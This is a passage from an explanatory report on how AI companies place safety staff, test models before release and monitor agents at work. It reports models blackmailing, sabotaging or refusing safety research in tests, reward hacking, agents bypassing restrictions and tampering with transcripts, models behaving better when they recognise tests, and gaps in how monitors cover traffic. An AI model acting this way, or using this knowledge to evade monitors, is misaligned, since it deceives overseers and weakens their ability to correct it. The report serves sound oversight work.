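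CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". CTech published the article before the denial, so its headline overstates what is known. However the teams are now organised, the company lost a lot of experience that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the former head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. New leaders will need time to learn which tests tend to give misleading results.

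### Google's move to global affairs

Google moved safety staff in the other direction, away from research. In early September 2026 it transferred about 90 people from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to global affairs, the department that runs lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal saw the internal email announcing the plan. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report, the team tests whether Google's models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

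Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff worried they would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

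The loss of contact may be smaller than it sounds. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary and so a weak source, reports that the team keeps its access to DeepMind's computers, and that the groups working on model behaviour, privacy and security stay where they were. Access to computers lets a team test models it already knows about, but it does not replace the informal conversations in which a colleague might mention that a recent training run produced something strange.

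Google had argued for closeness two years earlier, when Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* (April 2024) that Responsible AI teams were moving from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." He also promised clearer accountability. Google now expects similar benefits from moving people out. The two decisions may concern different staff, but the company has not publicly explained why closeness to the models matters less than it did.

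Google had also tried the policy arrangement before. A small group called Responsible Innovation reviewed the ethics of planned AI products, and it stopped the release of image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes. Most product teams did not have to consult it. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google moved the group into a compliance unit within global affairs in 2022, promising "more centralized governance", and that some members feared the move would skew their work. By early 2024 the group had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, according to OODA Loop's summary of the same article. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

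Putting safety tests under global affairs changes the conflict of interest. The department has to persuade governments that Google can be trusted with light regulation, and a worrying result from a biological weapons test makes that harder. But its managers don't have a deadline for finishing the next Gemini model, so they may be under less pressure than research managers to overlook such a result. The staff's stronger complaint is that the testing team could learn about new abilities late, and would then be late to test for them, however independent its managers were.

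The transfer was also part of a wider change in who runs DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced new arrangements for the laboratory in August, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lack of a new chief executive meant Google was partly absorbing DeepMind and the laboratory was losing some independence. A safety team there now has to appeal to Google's management rather than to the head of a fairly independent laboratory.

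### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

One team at Anthropic looks for flaws in the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations, and tries to show by experiment how they could fail. Hubinger, who leads the team, announced it in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024). The team also reviews some of the company's written risk reports.

The team's first large project, published as *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu et al., 2024), found that standard safety training could fail to remove deceptive behaviour that researchers had deliberately built into a model. The result was inconvenient for Anthropic, which uses such training itself. The paper did not show that any model had developed the behaviour by accident.

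The team combines features of the first two arrangements in the table. Its members are researchers inside the company, so they can understand a technical claim and try to break it, and they succeed when they find a flaw. Such a team could test a claim such as "our monitor would notice an agent stealing passwords" by building an agent that steals passwords and checking whether the monitor notices.

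However, the team's members still work for Anthropic, and many employees of AI companies own shares in them. Hubinger's announcement mentions no veto over releases, so management can release a model despite a critical review, though publishing the review makes that harder to do quietly. A few researchers can test only a small part of what a large company claims, so the usefulness of their reviews also depends on which claims they choose to examine.

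### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some safety staff have to talk to people outside the company, wherever their team sits. An outside evaluator with a million lines of logs may still need an employee to explain which ones come from a broken test. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how risky these conversations can be for the employee.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he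 had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job.

The accounts are partly compatible. A company may ask an employee to work with an evaluator but forbid sending certain documents, and the employee may reasonably think the evaluator needs them. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke a clear rule, misread a vague one or did what colleagues had always done. In 2024, OpenAI had already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had supposedly leaked.

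Whoever is right, a researcher who has watched three experienced colleagues lose their jobs will probably ask a manager before sending anything to an evaluator. The manager then controls what the evaluator hears, and under an integrated structure that manager may also be responsible for the model. The researchers' letter warned that people would become more reluctant to talk, though there is no public count of conversations that stopped. A written list of what staff may share without asking would protect both the company's secrets and the staff who handle them.

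### Knowledge against independence

People who favour integration argue that safety staff need to know the models and be able to change them. A researcher who sits with the training team hears about problems early, and her colleagues are more likely to accept a fix from somebody who understands their work. If a separate team handles safety, the people who build the model may also come to see safety as somebody else's job.

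One argument for independent safety teams is that staff who test a model may soften their reports, even without being asked, if the managers who want to release it also set their pay. Another is that placing safety staff in other teams can scatter the evidence, so that each team knows about one odd result and nobody knows how many there are in total.

There seems to be no published comparison of how much misbehaviour each arrangement detects at AI companies. Such a comparison would be hard to make from ordinary records, because a company that reorganises its safety staff usually changes its models in the same months. A rise in reported problems could mean that the staff are finding more or that the models are behaving worse. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said he wanted the company to work more like NASA's Apollo programme, which had enough redundancy to bring the Apollo 13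 crew home. Futurism's *Safety Theater* also reports that when a reporter pointed out Apollo's own safety failures, he replied that no new technology is free of risk, but a company should take all reasonable steps. His comparison with Apollo gives no evidence about where to put a safety team.

Accident investigations in other industries offer some evidence about where safety teams should sit. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety organisation lacked the independence and resources to challenge the shuttle programme. It also described safety staff who were too far from the technical work and had to argue in meetings against engineers with more information and better analysis. The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for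 the schedule.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that checkers who are very close to the work can have the knowledge that integration is supposed to provide but not feel free to use it. American regulators let some Boeing employees check aircraft on the government's behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and found cases in which these employees knew about a problem and did not tell the regulator (*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

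Both investigations followed a disaster, and investigators rarely study similar organisations where nothing went wrong. A better test comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Measuring smoke is far simpler than judging an AI model, and the auditors were outsiders rather than employees. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that experts report differently when the organisation under review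 does not control their pay.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, but the result fits the Google staff's worry that distance from the builders makes problems harder to find.

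These findings favour separating where safety staff work from who controls their careers, though organisation charts usually join the two. A researcher could sit with the training team, read its logs and attend its meetings, while a manager with no release date to meet decides her pay and receives her reports. A small central group could then compare results from all the teams. This would be awkward to run, because a distant manager finds it hard to judge technical work and research leaders may be less open with a colleague who reports elsewhere. A company could try it on a small scale by planting known faults in a test model and counting how many each group of staff finds and how many it reports.

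## Testing behaviour before release

Before anyone relies on a model, safety staff can test it on prepared scenarios, run it on tasks like those it will do after release, or search for faults that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI does all three, and its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment covers fixed tests, simulated deployment, adversarial auditing, and the monitoring of training and internal use, including the shortcomings of each.

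### Fixed sets of scenarios

A fixed test set is a collection of prepared situations, each with a rule for grading what the model does. To test for the fault in the invented case of the copied customer records, a tester might build a sandbox containing slow software tests, an old file with a password in it and a database of made-up customers. The instructions allow the agent to change only one collection of code. The tester runs the scenario 200 times, and a grader, usually another AI model, marks each run in which the agent uses the password. The result is the percentage of runs marked, say 6%. Testers call such a scenario a *honeypot* because it offers the model a tempting way to misbehave.

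Test sets can also cover everyday conduct. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set that measures how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec covers conflicting instructions, sensitive topics, honesty and much else, so the tests have to be broad.

Because each new model gets the same scenarios, a team can see whether a fix has worked. Low rates are harder to establish. If the agent never misuses the password in 200 runs, the true rate in that scenario could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If a company's agents met a similar situation 10,000 times a month, that rate would mean about 150 misuses a month.

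A fixed set of tests also covers only what its writers thought of. In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. They saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused its internal use of the model. The company then built new tests from those failures and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave better in real use. It now argues that a test should last about as long as the tasks it represents, since an agent that works for many hours has more chances to go wrong. OpenAI also concluded that no fixed set can predict everything a model will do.

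### Training on the test

When a test exposes a fault, the obvious fix is to train the model on similar cases. Anthropic tried this after finding in 2025 that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

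The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts using extra instructions that led the model to reason openly about its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

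Training on scenarios similar to the honeypot tests nearly eliminated misaligned behaviour in those tests, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which were released. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from the training scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

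Training worked better with conversations in which the user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice and explains its reasons. With only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material, the researchers matched what they had achieved with 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios. The resulting model also did best in an older version of Anthropic's audit. The results depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its draft answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

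These experiments used older models, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. They are still strong evidence that a company needs some tests that are not used in training. Without the separate audits, Anthropic would have seen a fall from 22% to 1% and had little reason to look further.

### Simulated deployment

OpenAI's simulated deployment replaces invented scenarios with requests that people have already made. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

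1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without names and other identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with AI graders whose instructions no longer change. If 30 replies in 100,000 deceive the user about a tool, the forecast for the released model is 30 in 100,000.
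5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

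OpenAI's older method, which used difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, was much less accurate. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation.

However, for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, largely because many rates had barely changed. Where rates did change substantially, the simulation came closer in 8 of 11 categories. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but 11 categories from one release is a small sample.

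Some models use a browser tool as a calculator and present this to the user as a web search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The researchers showed in hindsight that simulation would have exposed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, however, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, far below the real figure of 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

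Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because the files and websites they used may have changed since, and letting a new model repeat the work on live systems could be dangerous. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses. With these aids, a further model asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so in 11.6%. Before releasing GPT-5.5, the company replayed 120,000 sessions that its employees had run with GPT-5.4 and found that the new model was more misaligned in most categories.

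Simulation is unlikely to find very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a one in ten chance of containing at least one case. Old conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will ask of a more capable model.

Outside researchers do not have access to a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Predictions this accurate can distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but they cannot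 show whether a new model is slightly worse than the last.

### Adversarial auditing

An adversarial auditor tries to make the model misbehave, and changes approach when something doesn't work. People can do this by hand. For the exercise in which four teams looked for a model's hidden aim, Anthropic trained the model to exploit 47 known errors in the system that scored its answers. It held back five more errors to check that the model had learned the general habit. At first the model's answers readily revealed that its aim was a high score, so the researchers trained it never to reveal this. Otherwise, the teams could have found the aim by asking.

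Searching by hand is slow, and AI agents now do much of this work. Anthropic released an open-source tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the model being tested would hide a costly mistake from its manager. An auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the manager, makes up the tools' responses and adapts to what the tested model does. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception and other faults. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. Some models reported their supposed employer for wrongdoing even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

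A scenario that an AI model makes up as it goes along can look artificial. Testers at the UK's AISI added software around Petri to make its scenarios more realistic, then checked whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new transcripts less test-like than Petri's originals 74% of the time. The testers found no sabotage by four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research.

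A search may miss bad behaviour because the auditor model never tries the right situation or the judge overlooks a subtle lie. For its 2026 report on the future of oversight, AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, who disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence of misalignment. AISI also identified more than twenty ways in which current oversight could deteriorate, and said some of the deterioration could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends. Oversight is already deteriorating in one way, as models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

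### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use for *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured performance. A transcript's score is the share of answers that identify it as a test.

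The researchers measure a model's ability to recognise tests as the probability that it gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of the three big companies did better than its predecessors. These companies have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

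Li and colleagues treat such figures as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider, while working, whether it is being tested. They also assume the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Testers can measure how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought without being asked. Li and colleagues report that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model had so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

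A model's activations may show that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. In all six models studied in the same paper, a simple statistical classifier could use activations to separate test prompts from real ones. In Anthropic's automated audits, an AI investigator now examines each transcript with tools for interpreting activations, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice by the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

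### What a clean result means

To measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, evaluators change what it knows about the test and run the test again. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a honeypot that invited cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single honeypot.

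OpenAI's evidence suggests the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Stating that the situation was a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

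The two results may be compatible, because the line added to the honeypot also revealed roughly what the test was for. If so, testers should worry less about whether a model detects that it is being tested than about what it infers the test rewards.

An agent that can recognise tests may score well on them and still misbehave in real work. Suppose that an agent uses passwords it finds in 10% of the runs it believes are real work, but never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 2%, a fifth of the true rate. If better training lets it recognise 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the agent behaves the same way in real work.

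A test that finds no problems is stronger evidence when the model had little reason to suspect it was being tested. Simulated deployment has a clear advantage here. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of transcripts from traditional test sets. When testers have to use an artificial scenario, they can repeat it with its purpose stated and see whether the score changes. They can also compare test results with behaviour in real use afterwards, and Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track the difference directly.

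Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also affects the written case for its safety. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic relies partly on its alignment assessment to argue that its models have no severe hidden misalignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Who writes, reads and guards the tests

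AI models can write scenarios and grade transcripts, but people still have to decide what to look for and whether to believe the grades. A company could divide the work like this:

| Tool | Who prepares it | Who reads the transcripts | What the training team should not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scenarios | Specialists in the risk, with engineers who build the sandbox | Testers, who read every flagged run and a sample of the others | A reserved set of scenarios and its transcripts |
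| Simulated deployment | Data engineers, with privacy staff who check that personal details are gone | Researchers, who check the graders and follow up unfamiliar behaviour | The sampled conversations and the graders' instructions |
| Adversarial auditing | Researchers who write the starting instructions | Investigators, who try to reproduce each serious finding | The instructions, until the audit is over |

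Reading transcripts may take longer than companies expect. If an AI judge flags 4% of 5,000 transcripts and each takes 15 minutes to check, one person needs 50 hours, more than a working week. Hurried reading can also be worse than none. When peralice skimmed the runs in which a grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had given numbers that differed from those in its own code.

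Someone outside the training team should own the reserved tests. That person can tell the trainers, for example, that the model misuses passwords without sharing the scenarios that revealed it. Sometimes the trainers will need the full transcripts to understand a fault. The owner should then move those scenarios to the open set and commission new ones, and the release schedule has to allow time for this. Published tests also need replacing, because later models' training data may include descriptions of them. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used models whose basic training predated publication of the blackmail scenario.

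Trainers can fit a model to the reserved tests even if the scenarios are kept secret from them, for example by producing twenty versions and keeping the one with the best score. The owner of the tests should therefore limit how often the trainers can ask for a score, and record each request. This will be difficult if the owner and the trainers report to the same manager, as they might under OpenAI's new structure. Outsiders can check part of the arrangement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by the non-profit Transluce, due to start in December 2026, of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

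## Monitoring AI agents at work

After a model's release, its users rather than testers choose the situations it faces, and the agents at a large AI company may complete more sessions in a morning than a test set contains. In the invented case of the agent that copied customer records, the evidence was one command among several thousand lines of log. Whether anyone at the company learns of the copying depends on what the log contains, how much of it a monitor reads, and how many other alerts the same few people have to review.

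### What the log contains

An agent's log should contain the instructions it received, the files and web pages it opened, its chain of thought, and every command it ran, with the results. It should also identify the version of the model, the employee who started the session and the permissions the agent had. In the invented case, the command shows only that an agent logged in to a database. To see what was wrong with that, an investigator needs the engineer's instruction, which limited the agent to one collection of code, and the earlier step in which the agent found the password in an old file.

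An agent with wide permissions may be able to change files on the machine it works on, including its own log. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a study by Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of models, reports that models involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with their transcripts. A company can guard against this by copying each line of the log, as the agent produces it, to a separate system that no agent can write to.

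A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, take up too much space to keep. Suppose a model computes 10,000 of these numbers at each of 100 stages for every token, and each takes up two bytes. A single token would produce 2 megabytes, and a session of 50,000 tokens would produce 100 gigabytes. A company that wants to use activations therefore has to examine them while the model is running and keep only the results.

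### What coverage means

Coverage figures depend on which activity a company counts. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. For the company's internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, METR estimated in October that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

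Both figures can be right. If coding made up 85% of agent traffic and the company monitored nothing else, monitoring 99.9% of coding traffic would cover about 85% of all agent traffic. The two estimates also date from different months and concern different models. METR also counted eligible traffic, some of which might still go unmonitored.

The missing activity is unlikely to be a random sample. At OpenAI, it came mainly from custom-built or local set-ups. People with unusual set-ups probably include researchers who run experimental models with broad permissions, so if 0.1% of activity is missing, it may account for far more than 0.1% of the risk. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in had no such monitoring.

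Anthropic's monitoring has had similar gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes that the company's monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. After an incident in which a permission was bypassed, Anthropic could not confirm part of its account because there was no monitoring record to check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Those filters are designed to detect misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by agents, but a company could leave a whole group of users out of its agent monitoring in the same way.

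Organisations can find such gaps by comparing two independent counts of agent sessions. If the system that allocates computing power recorded 1,000,000 sessions yesterday and the monitor read 940,000, somebody has to find out who ran the other 60,000. Anthropic is also trying to prevent gaps. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes plans for controls that stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

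### OpenAI's March 2026 monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for coding agents that used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models, at maximum reasoning effort. The monitor received everything an agent had seen and done, including its commands and chain of thought, and the system sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

In the hypothetical case, an alert after 30 minutes would come too late to prevent the copying, but someone could still cancel the password before the agent used it again. Faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an agent acts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Until then, a company also needs controls that work immediately. OpenAI lists monitoring alongside alignment training, sandboxes and blocking safeguards.

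OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, roughly seven a day, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues a plan of its own. The alerts went to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation.

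OpenAI found that its agents could be too eager to bypass restrictions to finish a task, especially when the user's request unintentionally encouraged this. Some tried to upload files to the public internet. The company saw no evidence that the agents had aims beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

Some alerts are hard to interpret even with the full record. In one case somebody, or more likely an automated script, asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model began to answer with instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought the model was extremely confused, while some outside readers thought it was trying to make the questions stop. The transcript supports both interpretations, and a reviewer who chose the second would probably treat the alert as more urgent.

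A company that uses its latest model to monitor other copies of that model risks collusion, because a model with hidden aims could conceal them. OpenAI's researchers agree that they need to measure this risk, but they prefer a strong monitor for now because the misbehaviour they mostly see is an excessive focus on finishing the task or appearing to have finished it. They also run several monitors on each session, including older models, which are less likely to share a new model's faults but may not follow its work as well.

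### From probe to person

By October 2026 OpenAI had a monitoring system with four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Checks that need little computation come first, and later layers examine fewer cases in more depth. The table shows what each layer is suited to.

| Layer | What it works on | Cost | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal numbers, token by token | Very low | Signs of misbehaviour that the text may not show |
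| 1. Model-based reviewer | The record of the session | One reading by an AI model | Context, such as what the user allowed |
| 2. Investigative agent | The session and related files and logs | Many steps of AI work | Evidence from outside the session |
| 3. Automated investigation | Other sessions that may be connected | High, so suitable for few cases | Patterns across agents and teams |
| Human response | The evidence collected so far | Staff time | A decision, and the authority to act on it |

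An *activation probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations. Suppose a model has only two activations per token. Researchers run it on examples of cheating, where the activations average (3, 1), and on honest examples, where they average (1, 1). The difference between the averages, (2, 0), is the direction associated with cheating. To score a new token, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A token with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 5 = 5.6, and one with activations (1.1, 5) scores 2.2. The cheating average scores 6 and the honest average scores 2, so the researchers might set the threshold at 4, which would flag only the first token.

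Real models have thousands of activations at each stage, but the arithmetic is the same and uses numbers the model has already computed, so a probe takes little enough extra computation to run all the time. *Rogue AI agents* reports that OpenAI's classifiers check the model's activity at every token it produces and pass worrying signals on for deeper investigation.

Goodfire used this difference between averages to find a direction for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers used simple, artificial examples of code to find the direction, then checked its meaning by searching internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast in speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task later. Neither passage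 has much to do with the original code, which suggests that the direction represents a general idea of cheating.

The probes also caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. However, Goodfire tested three openly available models on standard agent tasks, and 50% to 96% of the runs contained reward hacking. When at least half the runs contain reward hacking, most flags will be correct even if the probe makes many mistakes. Serious misbehaviour at work is much rarer, so a probe that did well in this study could still produce mostly false alarms inside a company.

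The layers could work together in the invented case. A probe might respond when the agent decides to use the password it has found. The reviewing model would compare that step with the engineer's instruction and detect that the agent had gone outside the code it was allowed to work on. An investigative agent could open the database log, confirm the login and count the copied records. A wider investigation might find that agents belonging to four other teams had used passwords in the same way. The employee on duty would then have a page of evidence to read instead of several thousand lines.

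The reviewing model is expensive if it has to read everything. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists public prices of $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written for Luna, a cheap model, and $5 and $30 for Sol, the strongest model in that family. If an average session has 50,000 tokens and the reviewer writes 1,000 tokens about it, Luna costs about 6 cents a session and Sol 28 cents. For a million sessions a day, Luna would cost $56,000 a day and Sol $280,000. If probes select 1% of sessions and the reviewer also reads a random 5% of the rest, Sol would cost about $17,000 a day. A company pays less than the public price to run its own models, but the computing power still has to come from other work. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI has shifted a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems and to alignment research.

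OpenAI passes a random 5% of unflagged activity to the later layers of monitoring. Otherwise, those layers would receive only what the earlier ones had flagged, and a blind spot in the probes could go unnoticed indefinitely. Random sampling is better at finding repeated mistakes than a single disastrous act. Any one missed session has only a 1 in 20 chance of selection, but if agents make the same mistake in 20 missed sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 64%. With 60 sessions, it is 95%.

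### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when serious misbehaviour is rare. In a hypothetical company, agents complete 1,000,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second reviewer then keeps 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Total | Share that is real |
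|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | none yet | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 | 0.9% |
| After the second reviewer | 8.55 | about 20 | about 29 | 30% |

Bad sessions are so rare that fewer than one in a hundred of the monitor's flags is real, even though it correctly clears 99.9% of good sessions. The second reviewer raises that share to almost one in three but wrongly dismisses some real cases. Together, the two catch 85.5% of bad sessions and miss about three every two days.

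The example assumes that the second reviewer can recognise the monitor's mistakes. If both use similar models, the same odd but harmless command may mislead both. A reviewer that kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 2% would leave about 109 alerts a day for people. Copies of one model could also miss the same real case. This is a good reason to use different models, or to combine a probe that reads activations with a reviewer that reads text.

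Reviewing a random sample adds false alarms. If the second reviewer also read 50,000 unflagged sessions a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would add 50 alerts to the daily 29. A company may need a stricter threshold for the random sample, or may have to accept the extra reading to find what the monitor misses.

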